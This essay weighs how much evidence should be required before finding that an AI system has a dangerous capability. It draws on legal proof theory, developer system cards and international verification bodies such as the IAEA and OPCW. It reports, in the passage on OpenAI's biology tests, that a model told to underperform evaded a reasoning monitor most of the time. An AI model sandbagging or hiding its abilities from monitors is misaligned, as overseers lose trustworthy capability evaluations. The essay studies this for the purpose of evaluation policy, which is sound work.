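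Proving that a system lacks a dangerous capability may be impossible, because an evaluator can rarely rule out unlisted routes to that capability. Strictly requiring such proof could halt nearly every advanced system, including many harmless ones.

One compromise is to shift the burden of proof partway through. The body would first have to show that the system is close to the capability, for example because it passes several component tasks. The developer would then have to show that the system cannot do the whole task. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments describes a related idea. Because most tests are easier than the dangerous task, a commitment can include a "buffer" and take effect when tests suggest that the capability is near. Using a buffer means accepting more needless halts to reduce the chance of missing a capability.

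### Five probable elements and one improbable conclusion

A finding often depends on several elements. For example, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can meet Critical, the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, by finding previously unknown software flaws, turning them into working attacks, covering every level of severity, succeeding in many well-defended critical systems, and working without human help. If an assessor has a credence of 0.8 in each of these five elements, and they are independent, her credence in the whole claim is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

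The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this problem for courts in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In an English or American civil case, the claimant generally has to prove each element on the balance of probabilities, which many lawyers read as a probability above 0.5. A claimant who proves five independent elements to 0.8 each would win, although the claim as a whole is probably false. For the whole claim to be more probable than not, each element would need a probability above about 0.87, or about 0.93 if there were ten elements, but courts do not raise the standard in this way.

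Cohen concluded that legal proof does not follow the ordinary rules of probability. He proposed grading a claim by how many relevant reasons for doubt the evidence has eliminated. On his scale, a combined claim is as well supported as its weakest element, so five well-proved elements make a well-proved case. For a task with several stages, this rule has the same weakness as using the lowest component score, because it ignores the other stages.

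The simplest reply to Cohen is that the elements of a real case are rarely independent. If a witness is right about one part of a story, she is more likely to be right about the rest. But without evidence about dependence, five elements that each have a probability of 0.8 could have a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Each element would need a probability above 0.9 to guarantee that the whole claim is more probable than not.

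The statistician Philip Dawid's *The Difficulty about Conjunction* (1987) gives a different reply, based on how far the evidence moves a probability. Suppose each of the five elements starts at 0.50. All five together start at 1/32, or about 0.03. Evidence that raises each element to 0.8 multiplies its odds by 4, but it multiplies the odds of all five together by about 15. The evidence therefore supports the whole claim more strongly than any single element, which may explain why such a case seems convincing. The whole claim is still probably false, though, and a body that follows the cost rule needs the final probability.

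In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2013), the legal scholar Edward Cheng suggests comparing the claimant's story with each rival story separately. The story in which all five elements are true has a probability of 0.33. A story in which only one particular element is false has a probability of 0.08, and stories with more false elements are less probable still. The claimant's story is therefore more probable than any of its 31 rivals, although together they have a probability of 0.67. This may be a sensible way to settle a dispute between two people, but it is a poor way to decide whether to halt training, because the risk depends on the total probability that the system has the capability, however many ways there are to lack it.

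Unlike judges, who inherit their rules, the drafters of an agreement can choose their own. They can avoid the problem by applying the standard of proof to the whole statement instead of to each element. A credence of 0.33 in the whole statement would then justify a halt if the threshold were 0.10, but not if it were 0.50.

The opposite problem occurs when a trigger has alternative conditions. A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. If an assessor assigns each condition a probability of 0.40 and the two are independent, the probability that at least one is met is 0.64. A body that tested each condition separately against a threshold of 0.50 would find neither proved.

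### Statistics about other systems

Cohen's book also contains a well-known example in which a rodeo has 1,000 spectators but only 499 paid. The organiser sues one spectator, with no evidence except these numbers. The probability that the spectator did not pay is 0.501, yet most people think the organiser should lose. Otherwise he could win the same case against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

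Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such evidence. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), argued that it lacks a suitable causal connection to what this particular person did. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), pointed out that the organiser would have had much the same evidence if this spectator had paid. They also argued that people have less reason to obey a rule if courts will judge them by what others do.

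A developer could make the same objection if a body halted its training because most models of that size have the capability. Component tests are less open to this objection, because a system that could not complete a stage would probably have failed the test for it. But inferring success on the whole task from the component results often requires data from other systems. In the small Bayesian network, the 0.80 chance that a system can combine its abilities would come from other systems' results on harmless tasks. The developer could accept all of its own model's test results and still object that nobody had shown that this model could combine the stages.

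This objection is strongest when a determination carries blame or a penalty, but halting training need not imply that the developer did anything wrong. Courts accept DNA matches, which are also statistical evidence, and safety regulators often restrict a product because of what happened with others of the same type. It is reasonable to order a suspension and further tests based on statistics about other systems, and to require evidence about the particular system before a lasting halt. Running the system on a harmless version of the whole task would supply that evidence.

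### OpenAI's decisions

AI developers already have to decide who bears the burden of proof, but usually when considering extra safeguards rather than a halt. Safeguards can have a lower threshold, so a developer can be right to add them on evidence that would not justify stopping. If adding safeguards needlessly is a tenth as bad as halting needlessly, and safeguards would prevent the same harm, a threshold of 0.10 for halting corresponds to one of 0.01 for safeguards.

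OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the rules the company uses for these decisions. High is the level below Critical, and in biology it concerns whether a model can help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of the laboratory knowledge that OpenAI considers one of the main obstacles for novices. The tests' thresholds are based on human experts' performance.

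| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted refusals as successes because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. With refusals counted this way, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat it as High. Without the adjustment, Astra would have exceeded two.

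Using an upper bound for each score puts most of the burden of proof on whoever claims the capability is absent. OpenAI combined the scores by counting passes, and supported the result with outside testing and earlier laboratory studies. The four tests measure closely related knowledge, so the three passes are not independent evidence. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that new laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

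A model reaches the Critical level in biology if it can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI ran four tests of biological design, and Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them. On a test of predicting how well modified viral shells would assemble, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical in biology.

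This resembles ruling out a task with a blocking set, and the argument can be no stronger than the tests of the essential part. OpenAI describes its thresholds as preliminary, and three of them relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests are also indirect. For example, one involves ranking existing coronaviruses by how well they enter cells, which is easier to test safely than designing a new virus.

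Failures are even weaker evidence if a model can hide its abilities. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures. The monitor had caught nearly all of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures. This is evidence that Astra can hide its abilities on request, but not that it did so in the biology tests.

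OpenAI changed its standard of proof for cybersecurity within a month. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. It cited preliminary evaluations and expert assessments without giving scores, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra lacked this level of capability. Since it gave no probability, outsiders cannot tell whether its credence was closer to 0.05 or 0.50.

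On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones. During this test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts also gave Astra two well-defended targets, a browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering advice. After 29 hours Astra had broken out of the browser's protections, but the experts found that the browser version it attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

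Irregular's test results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, Astra's success rate averaged 59%.

OpenAI did not combine these results with a formula or publish a probability. It wrote that "all together" its investigation had led to the conclusion. The browser attack is better evidence than any product of component scores, because it covered everything from finding the flaws to running commands on the computer. But the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts described success against two. A body that required proof of every element might not accept that two is "many". If missing the capability would be much worse than adding needless safeguards, OpenAI's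 decision is easy to defend.

OpenAI's framework calls for halting development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, judged its new safeguards sufficient, and released the model on 3 September. In October it also designated GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, as Critical and released it with the protections it had built for Astra. OpenAI therefore found the capability, judged the safeguards and decided on the release itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

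### Anthropic's decisions

Anthropic took a similar precaution in 2025. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports trials of how much the model helped people trying to acquire biological weapons, along with virology tasks, expert testing and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic could not rule out that the model provided the level of help its "ASL-3" safeguards address, so it applied them. The version of its safety policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2* of an online summary of a later Anthropic system card.

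Anthropic now uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 is the ability to replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In June 2026, Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty". If Anthropic had applied the 2025 standard, which was whether it could rule the capability out, this much doubt might have been enough to treat both models as CB-2. Instead, it seems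 to have judged which conclusion the evidence favoured.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, found that the conclusion about Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on tests in which people worked with the model and looked for weaknesses. The model failed to provide good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas, or technical guidance with appropriate confidence. Such tests are closer to real use than multiple-choice questions, but their results depend on who took part and how well they used the model.

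Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later in September, again concludes that the model meets CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying". This reasoning, like OpenAI's argument about biological design, treats certain abilities as essential, so strong results elsewhere cannot make up for lacking them. The two findings are also not independent, because if Anthropic was wrong that those weaknesses disqualified Mythos 5.1, it was probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

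Anthropic stated these conclusions without giving a probability that either model had reached CB-2. A figure would have helped outsiders separate its view of the evidence from its view of the consequences of a wrong call. Two assessors who both put the probability of CB-2 at 0.20 could reasonably report different conclusions, one writing that the model probably falls short and the other treating it as having crossed the threshold.

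The distinction had little effect on the safeguards for these releases, since Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological protections as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the publicly available versions of the Mythos models. When the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, it described Fable 5.2's biological safeguards as equally robust, according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. The distinction would matter far more under an agreement that halted training at CB-2, and the developer would then gain much more from a finding that its model falls just short.

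## How international bodies have judged capabilities from partial evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic judge their own models, but an international body has to persuade governments, including those a finding would hurt. Several international bodies have spent decades making findings about weapons, disease and trade from partial evidence. They have mostly stated their conclusions in words rather than as numerical probabilities. When states rejected a finding, they often objected to who had made it and where the information came from.

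### Nuclear indicators and routes to a weapon

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Until the early 1990s, its inspectors concentrated on the material each state had declared. Mayhew (2021) recounts in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* that this approach missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which by one estimate could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993. Since then the IAEA has also looked for signs of undeclared activities.

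The IAEA organises this search with a collection of documents called the Physical Model. It describes the processes that lead to weapons-usable material and lists indicators of each, such as special equipment, imports or traces in the environment. Renda, Kim and colleagues define three grades of indicator in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*.

| Grade | Does the activity always produce the indicator? | Does the indicator prove the activity? |
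|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Yes | No |
| Weak | No | No |

Under a strict reading of its definition, a medium indicator is most informative when it is absent. Suppose every state that secretly enriches uranium shows a medium indicator, and so do 20% of other states. Finding the indicator has a likelihood ratio of 5, which would raise a probability of 0.05 to only 0.21. Its absence would rule out secret enrichment, but inspectors can rarely be sure it is absent when a state may be hiding it.

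These definitions also have no grade for evidence that proves an activity but isn't always present when the activity occurs, such as a purchase contract for equipment with no other use. Analysts can avoid this problem by grading indicators more loosely, according to how specific they are to one process. Neither version includes a rule for how many weak indicators add up to a strong one.

The IAEA combines the processes into routes. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes acquisition path analysis, which identifies the technically plausible ways for a state to get material for a weapon. For example, a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor could take four steps:

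1. divert uranium from the plant
2. make it into targets at a secret site
3. irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium
4. separate the plutonium at another secret site

Each route is an AND chain and the routes are alternatives, so the analysis has the same structure as an attack tree. According to Renda and colleagues, a route counts as plausible if the state could use it to acquire one "significant quantity" within five years. A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. They consider the time estimate the hardest part because it depends on both the difficulty of each step and the state's skill.

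Inspectors need to detect only one of the four steps that the state must complete. If they had an independent 20% chance of detecting each step, they would detect the programme 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). If one method of concealment hid all four steps, their chance would stay at 20%.

At declared facilities, the IAEA sets inspectors a target of a 90%, 50% or 20% chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. For secret activities elsewhere, it specifies the necessary effort only in general terms.

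The missing detection rate for secret sites matters because the IAEA draws its conclusions from an absence of evidence. If it has the fullest set of inspection rights in a state, completes its checks and finds no sign of diversion or secret activities, it concludes that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. Suppose an assessor starts with a 0.05 probability that a state is cheating. A clean inspection lowers this to about 0.005 if inspectors would have detected cheating 90% of the time, but only to about 0.04 if they would have detected it 20% of the time. Without the detection rate, nobody can calculate how much the IAEA's conclusion should lower the probability of cheating. The IAEA promises "credible" assurance and acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible.

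Path analysis helps the IAEA decide where to look, but a plausible route to a weapon is not itself a violation. The analysis covers only how a state could acquire material, not how it would build a weapon or whether it intends to. A treaty that halted AI training when a system reached a capability would be stricter in this respect, because the capability alone would be enough to trigger the halt.

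A group of IAEA staff evaluates each state and asks its government about anything inconsistent. An internal committee reviews the group's report, and the Director General then presents the conclusions to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states. Under the standard inspection agreement, the Board can report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted, so it doesn't have to prove that a weapons programme exists. The Board used this power against North Korea in 1993, after inspectors could not confirm that the country had declared all its plutonium.

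### Objections to judging each state as a whole

The IAEA used to inspect facilities of the same type in much the same way in every state with the same kind of agreement. It gradually moved to a "state-level" approach, in which its staff consider all the information about a state and decide how much inspection it needs. At an IAEA symposium, the Russian diplomat Berdennikov objected that this replaced universal requirements with the staff's judgment of each state.

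The dispute became serious in June 2012, although the IAEA had used the term "state-level concept" since 2004. Russia accused IAEA staff of making decisions "behind closed doors". Mayhew traces part of the distrust to a finding about Syria the year before. The IAEA had reported that a building in the Syrian desert, which Israel bombed in 2007, was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in breach of its obligations by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Much of the evidence came from US intelligence, and some states either had not known that the IAEA used such information or were uncomfortable with it.

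The Director General's first attempt to explain the approach, in August 2013, made things worse. Some states feared that political considerations would affect the conclusions. Senior officials also contradicted each other about whether two of the main terms meant the same thing.

The staff then invited written questions and held six technical meetings before producing the much longer document of 2014. The document promised no new powers for the IAEA or new duties for states. It described third-party information as a very small part of the total and said some of this information had turned out not to be credible. Mayhew reports that even some vocal critics received the document well, and credits the consultations for much of the change.

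By the end of 2022, the IAEA had prepared individual safeguards approaches for 133 states, according to its page *Development of a Safeguards approach*. Russia still objects, and its Mission to the UN argues that the IAEA may use only information whose credibility its staff would defend in an open debate. This would protect states from secret accusations, but it would also exclude intelligence that governments share only in confidence.

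### Iran's weapons research

The IAEA's investigation of Iran is probably the closest of these cases to judging a full capability from its components. In November 2011 the IAEA published an annex describing 12 areas of work relevant to building and delivering a nuclear weapon. It gave its conclusions in the *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

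| Area | The IAEA's conclusion in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Management | Before the end of 2003, Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating weapons work |
| Purchasing | Signs of attempts to buy relevant items, but none after 2007 |
| Nuclear material | No sign of a secret fuel cycle beyond what Iran had later declared |
| Uranium components | No work directly traceable to the weapon design information that Iran may have received |
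| Detonators | Relevant to a nuclear weapon, with growing civilian and conventional military use |
| Setting off explosives at many points | Relevant to a nuclear weapon and a few other uses |
| Explosive tests of mock components | Evidence did not support Iran's account of a building at the Parchin military site |
| Computer modelling | Iran had modelled a nuclear weapon, but the work was incomplete and fragmented |
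| Neutron source to start the reaction | One indicator was weaker than the IAEA had thought |
| Preparing a nuclear test | No new information |
| Fitting a warhead to a missile | Two workshops named in the documents existed, but there was no other new information |
| Arming and firing system | No new information |

The IAEA first assessed each area, then considered the "whole picture" by looking at the nature, amount and coherence of the information over time. It concluded that Iran had coordinated a range of relevant activities before the end of 2003 and continued some afterwards, but that these activities had not advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills and capabilities. The IAEA had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

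The conclusion describes what Iran had done and how far it had got, which is easier to support with documents and inspections than a claim about what Iran could do. It gives no probability, formula or standard of proof, and no estimate of how long Iran would have needed to build a weapon.

How much the 12 areas show together depends heavily on how their evidence overlaps. Several items had innocent uses. Either a nuclear weapons programme or a large conventional arms programme could explain all of them, so an analyst should not multiply their probabilities as if each item needed a separate innocent explanation. The modelling was stronger evidence because some of it was useful only for designing a nuclear weapon.

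In 2011 the IAEA judged its information "overall, credible" because it came from many independent sources that agreed about technical details, people and dates. But one set of documents, which the IAEA called the "alleged studies", contributed to at least four areas: nuclear material, test preparations, the missile and the firing system. If those documents were false, the case would weaken in all four areas. Inspectors found that the two workshops they visited matched the documents' descriptions. This made the documents more credible but did not confirm that anyone had worked on a warhead there.

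At Parchin, IAEA inspectors were looking for a large steel chamber that could contain a blast from 70 kilograms of explosives. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. When the inspectors gained access in September 2015, they found no chamber, and the samples contained no trace of such chemicals. Satellite images had shown that soon after the IAEA first asked to visit in 2012, Iran began altering the building, demolishing others nearby and scraping the ground. The IAEA concluded that this work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened. Because Iran had three years to empty the building, the chamber's absence was weak evidence of innocence.

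Iran denied that it had ever had a coordinated weapons programme. According to the IAEA, its Director General called the agency's assessment "factual, technically sound and balanced". The Board adopted a resolution on the assessment in December 2015 (World Nuclear News, *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*) and closed its consideration of the matter. Iran then sent the IAEA a summary of its own assessment, which the agency circulated as *Communication dated 7 January 2016 received from the Permanent Mission* (2016).

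Both sides could use the finding, which made it easier to accept. It stated that Iran had done weapons work, as Western governments had long claimed, and that the work had ended, which allowed the nuclear agreement of July 2015 to go ahead. Later reports on Iran have been more divisive. In June 2026, *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation to the International Organizations* (Ulyanov, 2026) supported a joint statement by Russia, Iran and China that disputed the legal validity of the IAEA's current report.

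### Iraq and the layering of judgments

National intelligence agencies made the best-known mistake in combining partial evidence about weapons. In October 2002, the US intelligence community judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The evidence included satellite images, purchases of aluminium tubes and reports from defectors.

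In July 2004 the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that most of the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support from it. One fault it identified was "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on earlier judgments without carrying forward the uncertainty in those judgments.

Trucks were an important part of the case on chemical weapons. Analysts saw tanker trucks near Iraqi munitions sites and associated that type of truck with chemical weapons. They inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and then that it had resumed making them. Suppose an analyst gives each of these three steps a probability of 0.7, given that the steps before it are right. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³, or about 0.34. If she treats the first two steps as settled, she will report 0.7. The conclusion could still be true for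 another reason, but she would need separate evidence for that.

A presidential commission also found in 2005 that the United States had started photographing these sites more often. Part of the increase in activity that analysts saw there in 2002 may therefore have come from the extra photographs.

The estimate recorded some dissents, but its main judgments followed the majority view. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the aluminium tubes were probably not for enriching uranium, and the State Department's intelligence bureau was not persuaded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

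UN inspectors, who returned to Iraq in November 2002, reported more cautiously. Their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in February 2003 that his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections and found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. Iraqi records left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. Blix warned the Council not to "jump to the conclusion" that this agent existed, but said he could not rule it out. In March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

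The Security Council had put the burden of proof largely on Iraq, which had to give a full account of its weapons. Iraq could fail to do so either because it was hiding weapons or because it had destroyed them without keeping good records. Council members disagreed about whether to give the inspectors more time, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 without waiting for a final finding. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States had set up to look for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

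### "Reasonable grounds" at the chemical weapons organisation

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had to decide who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. A joint investigation with the United Nations did this until 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to give the task to the organisation's own staff, who set up an Investigation and Identification Team.

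The team reaches a conclusion when there are "reasonable grounds" to believe it. UN commissions of inquiry use the same standard. They usually consider it met when a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, would lead an ordinarily prudent person to believe that something happened. The standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction. It has no agreed numerical value, but many lawyers would place it below the balance of probabilities.

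The team's 2023 report on Douma, a town near Damascus where chlorine killed 43 people in April 2018, shows how the team combines evidence. The team had 70 environmental and medical samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images, and computer models of how the gas spread and how two cylinders had fallen. It tested several explanations against this evidence, including the claim by Syria and Russia that opponents of the government had staged the attack by placing the cylinders by hand. The team found that the damage fitted cylinders dropped from a height, and it found no concrete information to support the staging claim. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

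Investigators who compare complete explanations will find it harder to lose track of uncertainty than it was in the Iraq estimate, because each explanation must account for all the evidence. The method works only if they include the true explanation, and it works better for events that leave physical traces. The team was judging something that had already happened, whereas a capability may leave no traces until somebody uses it.

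The team is not a court and can't make a final finding that a state has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. Member states decide how to respond to its reports. After the team's first report, on attacks in the town of Ltamenah in 2017, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its voting rights.

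Syria refused to let the OPCW team into the country and rejected its findings. Russia argued that the OPCW had no legal authority to assign blame, which it said belonged to the Security Council. It also argued that the team relied on biased sources and had not visited the sites. The argument about authority does not depend on how strong the evidence was. The objection about access is weaker coming from these two governments, because Syria had kept the team out. The findings still had consequences because the OPCW could act by a two-thirds majority and Russia had no veto there.

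### Nuclear tests, where states keep the final judgment

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 avoids much of this conflict by leaving the final judgment about the nature of any event to member states rather than to its technical staff. A worldwide network of stations records earthquakes, underwater sounds, very low-frequency sounds in the air and radioactive particles or gases. A data centre in Vienna combines these signals, locates each event and sends the results to member states.

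The data centre does help them by removing events that look natural. For example, it can screen out an earthquake that occurred far deeper than anyone could place a bomb. It can also compare the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that travel through its interior. When the interior waves are equally strong, an explosion generally produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake. The events that remain are those that the standard tests could not identify as natural, and the centre is not accusing anyone by leaving them in.

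Different kinds of evidence provide information that the others lack. Seismic waves can show within minutes that an explosion probably occurred, but a large chemical explosion produces similar waves. Radioactive gases can show that the explosion was nuclear, but they may take weeks to escape or never escape. Stations first detected such gases 55 days after North Korea's nuclear test in February 2013. Governments had condemned the test long before then, relying partly on North Korea's own announcement.

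Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a state that suspected a secret test could request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve. This sets a voting threshold for gathering more evidence but leaves each state to apply its own standard of proof. States with good intelligence agencies can add their own information to the shared data, while others depend more on the treaty's monitoring network. The treaty is still not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, and nobody has tried the inspection procedure on a disputed event.

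### Two yes answers out of four

The International Health Regulations of 2005 use a simple count. When health officials learn of an unusual outbreak, they ask four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox, require notification whatever the answers. Notification only starts an investigation. The WHO's Director-General separately decides whether the event is an international emergency, after advice from a committee of experts.

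In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) tested how consistently officials apply the rule. They sent ten fictitious events to the national offices responsible for notification in 193 countries, and about three-quarters replied. A majority of officials would have notified the WHO about six of the events. Agreement was typically 80% for those six events but only 55% for the other four.

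If 80% of officials choose one answer, two officials picked at random will agree 68% of the time. If only 55% choose it, they will agree about half the time, as they would if they tossed coins. Officials' agreement with a separate expert panel followed a similar pattern. Typically, 82% agreed with the panel about an event it considered notifiable, but only 51% agreed about one it did not.

The officials made more unnecessary notifications than missed ones, perhaps partly because the rule requires notification when at least two of the four answers are yes. Suppose an official answers each question correctly 85% of the time, and her mistakes are independent. If the correct answers are one yes and three noes, she will notify unnecessarily 34% of the time, because a mistake on any of the three noes can produce a second yes. If the correct answers are two yeses and two noes, she will fail to notify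 21% of the time.

This direction of error suits an early warning much better than it would suit a rule with serious consequences. The study also used written cases with nothing at stake, whereas a real official may worry that reporting an outbreak will damage her country's tourism or exports. This is a problem for the fourth question, because governments have the most reason to keep quiet about the events most likely to provoke trade restrictions.

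### Probability in trade disputes

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has gone further than the other bodies in defining what an assessment of probability must contain. Its members may restrict imports to keep out pests and diseases, but they must normally base the restriction on a risk assessment. If another member complains, a panel reviews that assessment. Until 2019, the losing side could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body.

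In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on Australia's ban on fresh Canadian salmon. Australia's assessment had identified diseases that the fish might carry, but the Appellate Body held that an assessment must also evaluate their "likelihood", which it took to mean their probability. Australia could express this probability in numbers or in words, and the risk did not have to exceed any minimum size. The ruling concerned pests and diseases. For additives and contaminants in food, the WTO's rules refer to the "potential" for harm, and the Appellate Body had said in an earlier case about hormones in beef that this does not require a probability.

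The assessment also has to address the particular route, because showing that a danger is likely in general does not show that one particular source would cause it. Japan restricted imports of American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. Its assessment considered several ways the disease might arrive but did not separately evaluate the probability that it would arrive on apple fruit. In 2003 the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this was inadequate.

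A later case directly tested the practice of multiplying the probabilities of steps. Australia had assessed the risk that apples from New Zealand would bring in fire blight and other pests. Its assessment divided importation into steps, used experts' estimates of the probability of each, and combined the results by computer simulation. Experts could choose verbal categories that corresponded to numerical ranges. "Negligible", for instance, meant a probability between zero and one in a million, with every value in the range equally likely.

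The panel found in 2010 that this choice could greatly exaggerate the risk. The average of that range is one in two million, so if Australia imported 100 million apples a year, an event with a "negligible" probability for each apple would be expected 50 times a year. If the true probability were one in 100 million, it would be expected once a year. The panel also found that several of the expert judgments lacked adequate support. The Appellate Body upheld the main conclusions on fire blight and on one of the insect pests, and rejected the argument that a panel should defer to expert judgment without being able to see how the experts had reached it.

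The WTO's judges check whether a government's risk assessment is coherently reasoned and supported by respectable scientific evidence, not whether it is correct. The government may rely on a minority scientific view. Checking an assessment in this way is less demanding than estimating the risk, and judges without scientific training can do it with advice from experts.

Australia began to admit New Zealand apples in 2011. States had strong reasons to comply with such rulings. A ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, rejected it, and a state that ignored it could face trade sanctions. The system is now much weaker because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases. A losing state can now prevent a panel's ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal, because the Appellate Body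 cannot hear it.

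## Whether an international body could accept each method

No international agreement yet obliges states to halt AI training when a system reaches a stated capability. Under such an agreement, an authorised body would have to make a determination, a formal finding that a system has reached that capability. A government that would be harmed by the halt would look for the weakest step in the finding. Those steps are easiest to see when the finding is set out as an argument.

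### The determination as an argument

Suppose the trigger is success on at least 10% of a stated population of targets, and the system is the one in the five-stage example. The determination would read:

1. Getting past stages A to E is enough to complete the whole task.
2. Success rates measured from prepared states carry over to real use.
3. The evaluators have bounded the effect of dependence between the stages.
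4. The resulting probability meets the threshold in the agreement.
5. Therefore the system has met the trigger.

A government could first object that the list of stages leaves out something every real attack needs, such as avoiding detection. This objection is easy to make, and a government that loses one such argument can raise another. The best reply is for the states to agree on the list before anyone tests a system. A government that later wanted to add a requirement would then have to show that skilled people fail without it. To bring an estimate of 0.31 below the minimum, the missing requirement would also have to stop about two-thirds of the runs that would otherwise succeed.

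The premise about prepared states is harder to defend. The government could object that the evaluators set up a clean state before every stage, and that its system would never reach such states by itself. If the system lost a quarter of its measured success rate at each of the four stages after A, its rate for the whole task would fall from 0.31 to just under 0.10. A loss of that size is believable, because in one of Højmark and colleagues' harmless tasks the choice of starting state changed the estimate by a factor of about forty.

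The body can reply by measuring the loss on a harmless task with the same structure. Suppose whole runs of that task succeed 60% as often as the results from prepared states predict. The same discount would reduce 0.31 to 0.18, which is still above the minimum. The government can object that the harmless task differs from the dangerous one. The body cannot fully rebut this, because the evaluators could not run the dangerous task, which is why they tested its stages separately. Finding similar discounts on several harmless tasks would make the objection less convincing.

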